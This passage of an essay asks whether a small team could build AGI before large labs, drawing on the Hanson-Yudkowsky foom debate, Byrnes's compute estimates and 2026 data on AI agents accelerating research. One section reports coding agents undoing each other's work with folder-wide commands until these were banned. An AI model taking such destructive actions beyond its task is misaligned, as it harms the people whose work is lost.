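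The hardest mistake to avoid is assuming that the next paradigm will develop like the last. In a 2018 essay reviewing 62 years of AI, Rodney Brooks concluded that the field was "not at any sudden inflection point" and advised journalists to ignore the small groups that called themselves AGI projects. He was right about those groups, but in June 2018 four people at OpenAI released the first GPT. He had had no reason to single them out. Someone who had studied only Cyc, Webmind and the Fifth Generation project would have been just as surprised by it.

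Byrnes makes the same point about forecasts based on LLMs. The Transformer and the LSTM already improve with compute at different rates, so he sees no reason why the next kind of learning algorithm should improve at either rate. In *Foom & Doom 1* he guesses that it could train a human-level system on something like one gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the compute that went into LLMs in 2022. He estimates 0–30 person-years of work, whereas he reads *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland and others, as requiring millions of person-years for the same progress.

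History can't settle that disagreement, but deep learning provides one comparison. It first looked impressive in 2012, when three people had trained AlexNet. If getting from there to today's systems had taken 30 person-years, those three could have finished by 2022. It took thousands of researchers instead, and Byrnes still doesn't consider the result AGI. He could reply that they needed so many people because deep learning, as they practised it, lacks the simple core he has in mind. That may be true, but then his estimate rests on his view of the brain, and no example from the history of AI supports it.

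## Whether a small group could get there before the large laboratories

A small group may be able to build AGI but take longer than a large company. Ten people might need eight years, for example, where a large company needs five. Whether the small group gets there first therefore depends partly on how fast the large companies move and how much they can learn from the small group's work.

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts from an argument Hanson and Yudkowsky had on a blog in late 2008. ("Foom" is slang for an AI suddenly becoming far more capable.) Yudkowsky thought a single project could pull so far ahead that the rest of the world would never catch up. Hanson expected progress to stay spread across many groups that copied and traded with one another.

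### A tool company that takes over the world

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which makes tools for making better tools. UberTool keeps its main improvements to itself and uses each generation of tools to build the next. It reveals itself only when its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

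The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse they had ever seen, along with hypertext and video conferencing. The team used its own tools to improve its tools, as UberTool would, and was years ahead of everyone else. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because useful tools also need "thousands of small insights" that come from a large community of builders and users.

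This is a stronger version of the point Hanson had made in 1998. A brilliant team can perhaps work out a few big insights by thinking alone, but it can't work out what a million users will find annoying that way. A weakness of the Engelbart example is that his tools helped people write and share documents without making them any cleverer.

Hanson also listed factors that affect how far the best competitor finishes ahead of the others. The gap grows if rivals start with very different resources, if winning once helps a competitor win again, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. It shrinks if information leaks, if rivals share standards, or if they need each other's products. Yudkowsky accepted these factors and added one he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes one of its inputs. He thought factors of this kind explained why human brains took over the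 world and Engelbart's team didn't. Hanson replied that he didn't see why AIs would build on their own successes any more than human teams with good tools do.

Much of this disagreement is about speed, because a head start matters more when capability grows faster. A project six months ahead of an otherwise identical one is 2% more capable if capability doubles every fifteen years, which is roughly how fast the world economy has grown. If capability doubles every month, the leading project is 64 times as capable.

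So far, Hanson's levelling factors have been strong. Yudkowsky expected AI projects' designs to differ too much for them to easily use each other's parts, but nearly every leading laboratory now builds on the Transformer. Researchers also take their knowledge with them when they change employers. Quality has depended on a few crucial choices, as Yudkowsky would have predicted, but Google and DeepMind published the two largest that Gundlach and colleagues identified, so competitors could use them and any lead was unlikely to last. Resources do vary enormously, but that helps the largest companies.

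### What Christiano called improbable

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, revisited the debate in 2022. He thought Yudkowsky had done better than Hanson on several points, including how general the winning methods would be. He disagreed with Yudkowsky about small groups, and people have since disputed exactly what he said.

In one essay, Christiano described Yudkowsky as "incorrectly predicting" that physicists were wrong about the Higgs boson, and also cited his opinion that real AI would probably come "from a small group rather than a large industry". In a footnote to *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes at first said Christiano was citing the small-group view as a failed prediction. A commenter objected that "incorrectly" applied only to the Higgs boson, and Byrnes changed the footnote to call the view evidence against Yudkowsky's judgement and expertise.

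The harsher wording comes from the comments on *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022), where Christiano wrote that the idea of nine people conquering the world with AI now looked "even more improbable and crazy than it did then". Later in the thread he added that the prediction "isn't yet settled", though "it's clear which way the wind blows". The claim he was judging, that nine people could take over the world, is much stronger than the claim that nine people could build the first AGI.

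His reasons apply to the weaker claim too. Leading AI projects had billions of dollars and needed enormous contracts for compute. Most of the work was engineering. Many laboratories had methods that were about equally good, so the differences between them came mostly from how much each was willing to risk.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where this discussion took place, thought teams of about ten often beat teams of a thousand in software, and expected them to keep doing so in AI. He recalled that OpenAI had about thirty people when it released GPT-2, and guessed that the right nine of them could have gone 80% as fast. Christiano agreed that GPT-2 had taken far fewer than ten people, and said GPT-3 probably took fewer than ten too, depending on how one counts shared infrastructure. But neither model came close to taking over the world, and he thought it was already hard for ten people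 to catch up.

Ten months later, a commenter returned to the thread to point out that OpenAI's list of contributors to GPT-4 had almost 300 names. Habryka accepted this as evidence against his view, but still thought many small groups would be less than a year behind the leaders.

Christiano also made predictions for the next five years, and most of that time has now passed. He correctly expected big models to remain the best, and compute budgets and teams to keep growing. He expected individual researchers to gain influence in absolute terms but lose it relative to the whole field, which fits the pay offers of 2025 reasonably well. His prediction that cleverness would matter less over time is more doubtful, because training models on automatically scored tasks was a clever idea that made a big difference. But OpenAI, already a large company, released the first well-known model trained this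 way.

### AGI on a gaming card

Byrnes thinks trends in LLMs are the wrong evidence because he expects a new paradigm to need so little compute that a gaming graphics card could train AGI. He guessed it would take a thousandth of the compute that went into the leading LLM of 2022.

That model was GPT-4, which took about 2×10²² FLOP × 1,000, or 2×10²⁵ FLOP, so Byrnes's figure is about 2×10²² FLOP. An H100 running at 15–35% of its peak would need 16,000 to 37,000 hours, costing $32,000 to $74,000 at $2 an hour. Ten H100s would take two to five months. Byrnes expects training runs of a couple of weeks on about ten H100s. His figures are rough and don't quite match, but a small group could afford any of them.

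Byrnes's estimate of 0–30 person-years covers only the work of getting from a "clearly relevant" system to superintelligence. By "clearly relevant" he means that the new AI paradigm is doing something visibly impressive, such as helping with AI research, or that many people believe it will soon lead to AGI. The new paradigm hasn't reached that point, which LLMs passed long ago, and Byrnes stresses that getting it there will take a lot of work.

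Byrnes doesn't estimate how much work the earlier stage will take, so the 30 person-years can't be used to decide how large a project to start today. If the earlier stage takes 5,000 person-years, the last 30 add little to the total. His estimate is about how much warning the world would get. He puts the time between the two points at no more than about two years, and wouldn't be surprised if a single training run passed both. He guesses that the whole process will take another 5 to 25 years, most of it while few people are paying attention.

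AI systems do most of the millions of person-years of work that he reads into *AI 2027* for the same step. In the scenario, the leading company's AI systems do as much work as 50,000 excellent programmers at thirty times human speed, which is 1.5 million person-years every year.

#### Why the last step might be short

Byrnes's main reason is that he infers from the brain that intelligence has a simple core. He also thinks that LLMs quickly gained a lot of ability by imitating human text, but that this makes it hard for them to go beyond what people already know. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself. He compares it to AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. Getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but making it far better than any human took little more.

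A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* used data from a closely related Go program to estimate that going from skilled human to strongly superhuman level takes 30 to 300 times as much compute. That is a large increase for a company whose training runs already cost a billion dollars. But if reaching human level costs as little as Byrnes thinks, 300 times as much is at most $22 million, which a well-funded startup could pay.

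The same commenter raised a more serious problem for small groups. The first version of a new algorithm will be less efficient than later ones, so it will work first for whoever has the most chips. The commenter expects a large cluster to train a system that can do big parts of AI research more than a year before a gaming card can train a superintelligence.

The training run for Grok 4 took about 25,000 times as much compute as Byrnes's 2×10²² FLOP. If the new algorithm became three times as efficient each year, a company that could afford Grok 4's run could use the algorithm about nine years before a small group limited to Byrnes's figure. If it became ten times as efficient each year, the company would be more than four years ahead. For the small group to be only two years behind, efficiency would have to improve about 160-fold a year.

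Byrnes answers that researchers will find the easy efficiency gains early, while the method is still obscure, because nobody wants to wait a year for a training run. This seems plausible for people who have only a few chips, since they can't develop an inefficient version. But the argument works only if the large laboratories ignore the method until it is efficient. They might if LLMs are better at everything it does, but they might instead assign a few people and ten thousand chips to it.

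Byrnes also expects researchers to develop the new paradigm by publishing work on toy models. Publishing makes it more likely that somebody finds the paradigm, but harder for a small group to stay ahead. Ten people would need three years for his 30 person-years. A company that learned of the method could assign 300 people to it. Even if duplicated work made thirty times the staff only about five and a half times as fast (a λ of 0.5), they would finish in less than seven months. To finish first, the ten would have to keep the method secret for most of the three years, or the job would have to take far less than 30 person-years.

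Byrnes could also be entirely right about the science while the small group turns out to be ten people inside Google DeepMind.

### Would somebody have found it already?

The usual objection to Byrnes is that if there were a cheap way to build AGI, somebody in such a well-funded field would have found it. In a 2021 discussion between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, their colleague Rob Bensinger questioned this kind of argument, pointing out that such an algorithm either exists or doesn't, regardless of how small most innovations are. Christiano argued in the same series of discussions that the more people have searched an area, the more work it usually takes to do much better.

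Suppose you start out thinking there is a 50% chance that an algorithm for AGI exists that needs little compute. If researchers would have had a 50% chance of finding such an algorithm by now if it existed, their failure to find it lowers your estimate to 33%. If they would have had a 90% chance, your estimate falls to 9%. So the strength of the objection that nobody has found one depends on how hard people have searched in the right places. Thousands of researchers now work on improving LLMs, but their work is weak evidence about whether an algorithm unrelated to LLMs exists.

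Byrnes can avoid much of this, because the brain proves that some algorithm for general intelligence exists. If he is certain of that, failed searches can only show that the algorithm is hard to find. But the brain doesn't prove that the algorithm will run on a computer chip with little computation, which a small group would need.

#### The Riemann hypothesis, one year later

Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis, which was unsolved when he wrote, as an example of a problem whose solution might be simple but still very hard to find.

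On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis with the company's model Claude. He released it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that the proof contains 175,187 files and about 17 million lines, and that every check succeeded. Alpöge said that the version in ordinary mathematical writing ran to more than 250,000 pages, but later admitted that this was a joke. The real figure is 60,000, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026).

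Most of that length was unnecessary. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and some colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. At forty lines a page, it would fill about 1,900 pages.

The proof is still intricate. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into fourteen components and locates the difficulty in one estimate, from which two well-understood steps lead to the Riemann hypothesis. Attempts to explain the proof to people have mostly succeeded with the easier steps. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide reduces the hard part to thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove. Holtz's *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (2026) gives a much shorter derivation, but also leaves the central arithmetical bound unproved.

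Byrnes was right that a famous problem like the Riemann Hypothesis, posed in 1859, can stay open for a very long time and then be solved suddenly. He was also right that clever people can fail to find a solution that exists. But nobody has yet found the elegant proof he thought possible. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a number theorist's comment that the argument uses most of the number theory of the last fifty years. If AGI is like this, somebody may find it suddenly, but only after a large community has built the parts.

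The proof could still get shorter, and Alpöge expects that it will. Two weeks is very little time to simplify something like this.

The way Alpöge found the proof is less encouraging for small groups. In one sense he did it alone, after months of guiding Claude, but he worked at one of the largest AI companies and used its model. By his own account, Claude far outpaced him towards the end. Under the counting rule for teams, Claude's work counts as compute. An outsider with the same ideas and a weaker model might have found nothing.

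### Have language models stalled?

Byrnes's case for small groups depends on LLMs not reaching AGI first. In 2025 he wrote that they never would, whatever developers added to them, and that people would find out "quite soon". His main reason was that a system that learns by imitating human text should struggle to get beyond human knowledge.

The 2026 results are hard to fit with that explanation. Nobody had written down a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for Claude to imitate. Torres also lists 377 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. These results are also hard to fit with Byrnes's expectation that LLMs would remain ordinary research tools, comparable to a programming library or a search engine, because such tools don't prove theorems faster than number theorists.

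Mathematics may be a special case. A computer can check a proof, so developers can train a model on its own successful attempts instead of human examples. Nobody can score a business plan this way. GPT-6 Astra's poor results on office work, and the San Francisco shop that lost $62,000 under an AI manager, suggest that this difference matters. Alpöge also had to choose the problem and steer the work for months. No AI system has passed Byrnes's test of founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars a year without help.

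So Byrnes's conclusion could still be right, even though his explanation now looks too strong. He could say that LLMs go beyond human knowledge only on tasks that a machine can mark. But this is a narrower claim than the one he made in 2025, and the number of such tasks keeps growing.

The chance that a small group builds AGI first with a new paradigm can't be higher than the chance that LLMs don't do it first. Someone who gave LLMs a 20% chance in 2025 and gives them 60% now should therefore halve the odds of Byrnes's scenario, even if they agree with everything he believes about the brain.

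### Small laboratories as a test

Several small laboratories have tried to compete with the largest companies, and they differ in what they are short of.

| Laboratory | People | Money | What it had released or shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Over 50 in August 2026 | About $7 billion | Nothing by 26 August 2026 |
| Thinking Machines | About 30 at its launch in 2025 | $2 billion in its first round | A service for adapting other companies' open models |
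| DeepSeek | About 200 named on its V3 paper | A hedge fund's backing | V3 and R1, both close to the leaders |
| Moonshot | Roughly 300 | Over $1 billion in one 2024 round | Kimi K2, a leading open model |
| Keen Technologies | A handful | $20 million | A robot that learns Atari games |

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is the clearest example of a bet on talent. Ilya Sutskever, who worked on AlexNet and later became OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024. They planned to build superintelligence without selling anything first. SSI has a small staff but a lot of funding, about $140 million per employee based on the figures in Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026).

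Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is also getting more compute. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reports a July 2026 deal in which Nvidia invested in SSI and agreed to increase SSI's compute about tenfold. Sutskever said that SSI had research "worthy of scaling up". Nvidia said it had seen the secret research and found real progress, but it also sells SSI the chips. The deal is some evidence against the idea that a gaming card is enough, since the founder of a small laboratory with unusual freedom chose to get much more compute. Byrnes could reply that SSI hasn't found the right paradigm.

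SSI had still not released a model on 26 August, when Globes reported an investor's remark that the first one would appear by early the following week. The article also repeats claims that the model can keep learning after training. That would be a big step beyond current LLMs, but the claims came from unnamed experts and a researcher who reported using a model from an unnamed company. A forecaster shouldn't count them as evidence of what 50 people can do.

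Small laboratories can find it hard to keep their people, as Thinking Machines did. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, started it in early 2025 with a group of well-known researchers. Within a year one co-founder had left for Meta and two others had gone back to OpenAI. SSI also lost Gross, then its chief executive, to Meta. When a team's whole advantage is a few exceptional people, a rich competitor can take part of that advantage by hiring some of them.

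#### Fast followers

DeepSeek has the best results of the five for its size. The final training run for V3 took 2.8 million hours on H800 chips, or about $5.6 million at $2 an hour. It used roughly 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP, a sixth of the compute used to train GPT-4. V3 performed nearly as well as GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier. R1, a model trained to reason through problems step by step, performed nearly as well as OpenAI's o1 about four months after OpenAI first showed o1.

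This is strong evidence for the copying claim, and it shows that a couple of hundred people can stay within months of the leaders. It is weaker evidence for the race claim, because both models reached a level OpenAI had already shown was possible. OpenAI also said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek also had substantial resources. The $5.6 million left out all its earlier research and experiments, and its parent company had bought about 10,000 Nvidia chips before the United States restricted their export to China.

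DeepSeek did lead in some methods. In 2024 it introduced a way to compress the memory a Transformer needs when it runs, which other companies adopted. Moonshot similarly made the Muon optimiser work on a trillion-parameter model. So a laboratory with a few hundred people can be first with an efficiency method while following others in overall ability. Being short of chips probably helps, since it gives researchers a strong reason to look for more efficient methods.

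#### A different paradigm

Keen Technologies comes closer to testing Byrnes's idea than these four laboratories, none of which tests it directly. John Carmack, the programmer behind the video game *Doom*, founded Keen in 2022 and later brought in Sutton. Carmack has said that the code for AGI will probably be tens of thousands of lines, which one person could write, and that fewer than six key insights are missing, each short enough to fit on the back of an envelope. Hanson argued against almost exactly this view in 1998.

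Keen works on systems that learn continuously from their own experience. In 2025 Carmack demonstrated a robot that watches an Atari screen through a camera and learns to play by moving a real joystick. The research is interesting but very far from an AI that can run a company. Carmack and Sutton were aiming for a first sign of general intelligence around 2030, so it is too early to say they have failed. Byrnes would also expect a group on the right track to look unimpressive until shortly before it succeeds, which makes his view hard to test by looking at small laboratories.

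Other researchers who want to replace LLMs have raised far more money. Yann LeCun left Meta to start AMI Labs, which builds systems that learn to predict what happens in the physical world. The company raised about $1 billion in early 2026, which suggests that he also expects to need more computing power than a gaming card provides.

#### Small laboratories that succeed grow

Christiano pointed out in 2022 that people who start an AI company usually expand it greatly before building their most impressive systems. OpenAI started with about a dozen people, and Anthropic with a small group that had left OpenAI. Both now employ thousands. Judging small teams by the laboratories that are small today is therefore misleading, because the most successful small teams have since grown large.

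To beat the large laboratories as a small group, a team would also have to stay small. If ten people find the key insight, then raise $5 billion and hire 2,000 others to build AGI, a large company will have built it, even though a small group started the work. The ten would have to prefer staying small, either because growing would give away their secret or because they didn't need anyone else. SSI may be staying small to protect its secret, but nobody has yet shown an example of a group at the frontier that didn't need more people.

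### What this means for limits on data centres

Governments can regulate AGI through data centres only if AGI needs them. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's 2025 law on frontier models applies above 10²⁶ FLOP. A training run of 2×10²² FLOP, Byrnes's figure, would fall below these thresholds by factors of 500 and 5,000.

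Byrnes therefore expects little from such rules. He thinks no government could track the tens of thousands of groups able to use the new method once it is public, because ten H100s are cheap and easy to get. He also doubts that governments could stop people from publishing research on toy models. In the 1990s the United States tried to control the export of encryption software, but people spread it anyway, and courts ruled against the controls.

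If LLMs lead to AGI, limits on compute are much easier to enforce, because a cluster of 100,000 chips is very hard to hide. But a fixed limit still gets weaker over time. If efficiency triples every year, a system that needs ten times the permitted compute today would fit under the limit in about two years, and one that needs a hundred times as much would fit in about four. The delay might be longer, because the largest past gains came from methods that work best at large scale, and a limit would slow the search for more of them.

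Habryka worried in 2022 that if the large companies stopped, teams of five to ten people would soon catch up and become just as dangerous. He later guessed that a team of ten would need at least three years to reproduce the leaders' results at a tenth of the cost. If that guess is right, a halt would provide some time, but the government would need to know how to use it.

A limit on compute could also change who builds AGI first. It would hold back companies with large clusters but not a ten-person group, and it would give every researcher a reason to look for methods that need less compute. If Byrnes's critic is right that an inefficient version would appear first on a large cluster, a strict limit would also prevent that early version and the warning it would have given. This isn't a reason to reject limits, since they would slow the route that currently looks most likely. But a government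 that adopts them should expect small groups to have a better chance of being first than they have now.

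## What changes when AI systems do the research work

Ten people can do more in 2026 than ten people could in 2020 because AI agents do part of the work. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, for example by writing code, running it and fixing whatever fails. Agents count as compute under the rule for counting team members, so they don't add to a team's size. But a forecaster can no longer tell from the headcount how fast the team will work.

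Effective research labour is a better guide than headcount. It is the number of people it would take to match a team's output without AI agents. If six people with agents get as much done as ten people without them, their effective research labour is ten.

The figures that companies publish mostly measure something other than effective research labour. OpenAI's September report *Research acceleration* (2026) gives 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in the company's research organisation. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure counts the time agents spend running. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed repair adds a full workday to the total but no effective research labour.

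Epoch AI has tried to estimate completed work more directly by showing code changes to three AI models and asking how long a person would have needed to make them. This estimate leaves out failed attempts but still counts code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, raised a similar objection to asking what fraction of a company's work AI does, because companies with agents take on different work from those without them.

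### What Anthropic, OpenAI and METR measured

In a securities filing in October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. The amount of code is a poor measure of research progress, since nobody believes Anthropic is progressing 45 times as fast as in 2024. Redwood Research guessed in October 2025 that engineers whose AI wrote 90% of their code would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value. Models have improved a lot since then, so the productivity gain may now be larger.

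Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers research as well as code. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a tree of 542 kinds of work. Claude investigated how staff did each kind, and a separate copy of Claude graded the AI's part in it on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy.

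By this measure, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could do most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. It led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously. If the 26% took people no time and nothing else got faster, the same staff could do 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as much. Supervision does take time, but Claude also speeds up the other 74%. The measure's obvious weakness is that Claude assessed its own contribution.

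OpenAI's November report, also called *Research acceleration*, looks at whether agents finish the tasks researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without help 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success also depended on the kind of work, with rates of 79% for watching training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs models for users. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so better models may not explain all of the improvement.

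METR tried to measure how AI has affected the pace of progress at Anthropic. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, studying internal data and holding about fifteen interviews. The calculation, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises, uses Anthropic's index of its models' combined benchmark results. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

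Anthropic's estimate was similar, though its public wording suggested a smaller speedup. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in a public document in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and no comparable company worked without AI over the same period. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

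### How many people the agents replace

A survey in OpenAI's November report comes closer to measuring effective research labour. The 101 respondents said what they would give up to keep their frontier agents, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its compute. Someone who would give up 40% of headcount thinks six people with agents are worth ten without them, so each person with agents counts as about 1.7 people.

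Those two answers also give a rough estimate of how much agents speed up research. If both losses would slow progress equally, the labour-and-compute formula with s at 1 implies a labour weight of 0.41, and agents then make research about 23% faster. People are not very good at answering hypothetical questions like this, but these respondents had at least used the agents every day.

METR's figures for Anthropic imply a bigger effect. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. How much extra labour that would take depends on how productive researchers must become for progress to double. METR's guess was about 3.5 times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a guess of about five times, and suggests that the AI Futures model implies about eight. With s at 1, these three figures imply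 that agents have made Anthropic's researchers about 2.7, 3.5 or 5 times as productive, respectively.

So a reasonable estimate is that a frontier researcher in late 2026 does the work of 1.7 to 5 people. Counting the agents' running time as human work would give a higher figure. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day for October. If each equalled a day of human work, every researcher would do the work of almost seven people, including their own.

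### Two big jobs with a fixed goal

One person can do far better than that on the right kind of project. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, and joined Anthropic when it bought the project in December 2025. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he moved all 535,496 lines of Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust in eleven days in May. Rust catches many common memory errors before a program runs, and Bun had had many of these errors.

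Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate Zig's patterns into Rust's, and had Claude write the rules down. He then tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. One copy of Claude translated each file, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and a fourth applied the corrections. About 64 copies worked at once. When Sumner noticed a repeated mistake, he changed the instructions instead of correcting the code by hand.

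The agents also had trouble coordinating. Within about two minutes of the start of the full run, some were undoing others' work with commands that affected the whole shared folder. Sumner banned those commands and divided the agents among four copies of the project. The ban went into every agent's instructions, so the agents, like a person, needed to learn it only once.

The work cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have taken about a year. By that estimate, he had the equivalent of roughly a hundred engineers working for those eleven days. The new version introduced 19 known regressions, all of which the team has fixed. In July, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the Rust version running inside Claude Code, Anthropic's widely used coding tool.

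Mathematics provides a similar case. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents wrote it in eleven days under one researcher. The theorem says that no three positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles, with help from Richard Taylor, proved it in the 1990s. A group led by Kevin Buzzard at Imperial College London began a computer-checked version in 2024, and planned to spend five years just reducing the proof to results known by the 1980s.

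Both jobs were enormous, but neither required anyone to decide what the result should be. Bun in Rust had to behave like Bun in Zig, and Sumner had a test suite with more than a million checks to show whether it did. A proof checker does the same for mathematics and is stricter, because a test suite can miss a mistake in a case nobody thought to test. Most research has no such check, so if an experiment fails, the idea may be bad, the code may have a bug, or the model may have been too small.

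The time spent explaining tasks and checking results can determine whether an AI agent speeds up research. Suppose a researcher gives an agent a task that would take three hours by hand, spends half an hour explaining it and checking the result, and does the task by hand if the agent fails. If the agent succeeds 46% of the time, the average task takes 0.5 + 0.54 × 3 hours, or about 2.1, so the researcher works 1.4 times as fast. If explaining and checking take an hour and a half, the average rises to 3.1 hours, which is slower than working without the agent.

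With an automatic check, the agent can try again after a failure. If each attempt has a 46% chance of success, five independent attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one success, and the check will identify it without using any of the researcher's time. The true chance would be lower because real attempts often fail for the same reason, but the advantage is still large.

### What agents would cost a group of ten

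OpenAI values the median researcher's use of agents in October at $2,400 a day, at list prices for outside customers. Ten people using that much would spend $6 million over a year of 250 working days. Researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth a day, which would be $57.5 million a year for ten people.

A well-funded startup could easily afford the $6 million, which is less than the roughly $10 million a year that ten ordinary researchers at a frontier laboratory earn together. A single experiment at a hundredth of Grok 4's scale would cost about as much even at the lowest estimate, so the group's experiments would probably cost much more than its agents.

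The bill is growing fast, though. In mid-August the median was a little over $600 a day, which would have cost the group $1.5 million a year. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* bases its estimate on spending at list prices. Six more doublings would raise the group's bill from $6 million to $384 million. That rate can't last for long, and part of the increase came from researchers switching to more expensive models. But a small group that budgets for October 2026 levels of agent use may find within a year that its rivals use far more.

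If agents make each person 1.7 times as productive, a group of ten that spends $6 million a year on them gains the labour of about seven more people, at roughly $900,000 per extra person-year. Sumner paid $55,000 per person-year. The two figures rest on very different kinds of guesses, but the gap is large enough to suggest that agents are cheap for work a machine can check and fairly expensive for research.

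### Who gains more from agents

Agents are especially useful to people who lack colleagues. A ten-person group can't employ a specialist in everything, but agents can fill some of the gaps. In OpenAI's study of how agents are changing work, more than a quarter of what staff in business departments did with the coding agent Codex was engineering or coding. According to OpenAI's September report, several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell in 2026 as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding them. So a researcher who leaves for a small company now gives up less help.

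Large laboratories have agents too. If agents multiply everyone's labour by 1.7, a group of ten does the work of 17 and a laboratory of 1,000 does the work of 1,700, which is still a hundred times as much. The small group catches up only if it gets more out of each agent than the laboratory does. That is possible, since the laboratory's people already duplicate some of each other's work and may soon have more code than they can review.

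If agents improve until they can replace researchers outright, headcount will hardly matter, and each organisation's labour will depend on how many agents it can run. A small group would then be short of chips instead of people. If it spent $50 million a year on agents, OpenAI could spend a hundred times as much with a tenth of its compute commitment for 2026.

Large laboratories also use their best models before outsiders do. Sumner had a version of Claude Fable 5 that Anthropic hadn't yet released. The journalist Zach Mink argues that early access gives laboratories time to learn how to use a model for research, and that large budgets then let them do it on a large scale. Outsiders can also lose access. Gergely recalls in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that US export controls had made Fable unavailable when the two met. A small group could avoid this risk by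 running an open model on rented chips, but that model would usually be weaker.

METR's figures give some reason to think that Anthropic is pulling ahead. METR finds that progress has sped up by a factor of 1.9 for Anthropic's models alone, but 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR offers two more mundane explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others'. Anthropic also described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ...", so it evidently believes it knows something useful that its competitors don't.

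### Teams that grow and then shrink

Whether agents make research teams larger or smaller is a separate question from who wins. The economist Johan Fourie thinks they will do both, in that order. Fourie, in *AI and the Research Team*, imagines a laboratory with one leader, who has a fixed amount of judgement, C, and a limited amount of attention. The leader directs a quantity X of execution, such as coding, experiments and working out proofs. Output is

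Y = C^(1−β) × X^β

where β lies between 0 and 1, so each extra unit of execution adds less than the one before. AI does a share σ of the tasks in each unit, at r times the cost of a person. If a unit costs 1 without AI, it costs c = 1 − (1−r)σ with it.

In the model, the laboratory does more execution when it gets cheaper. It expands until another unit would cost more than it adds, so X is proportional to c^(−1/(1−β)). People do only the tasks that AI can't, so the number of helpers is proportional to (1−σ) × c^(−1/(1−β)). As σ rises, each unit of execution needs fewer people, but the laboratory does more units.

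The middle column below shows how many helpers a leader who starts with ten would have under Fourie's benchmark values of 0.6 for β and 0.1 for r. Fourie assumes the laboratory can pay for any expansion that is worth its cost. The last column instead holds spending on execution fixed.

| Share of tasks that AI does | Helpers, if the budget can grow | Helpers, with a fixed budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 10 |
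| 50% | 22 | 9 |
| 93% | 65 | 4 |
| 99% | 25 | 1 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

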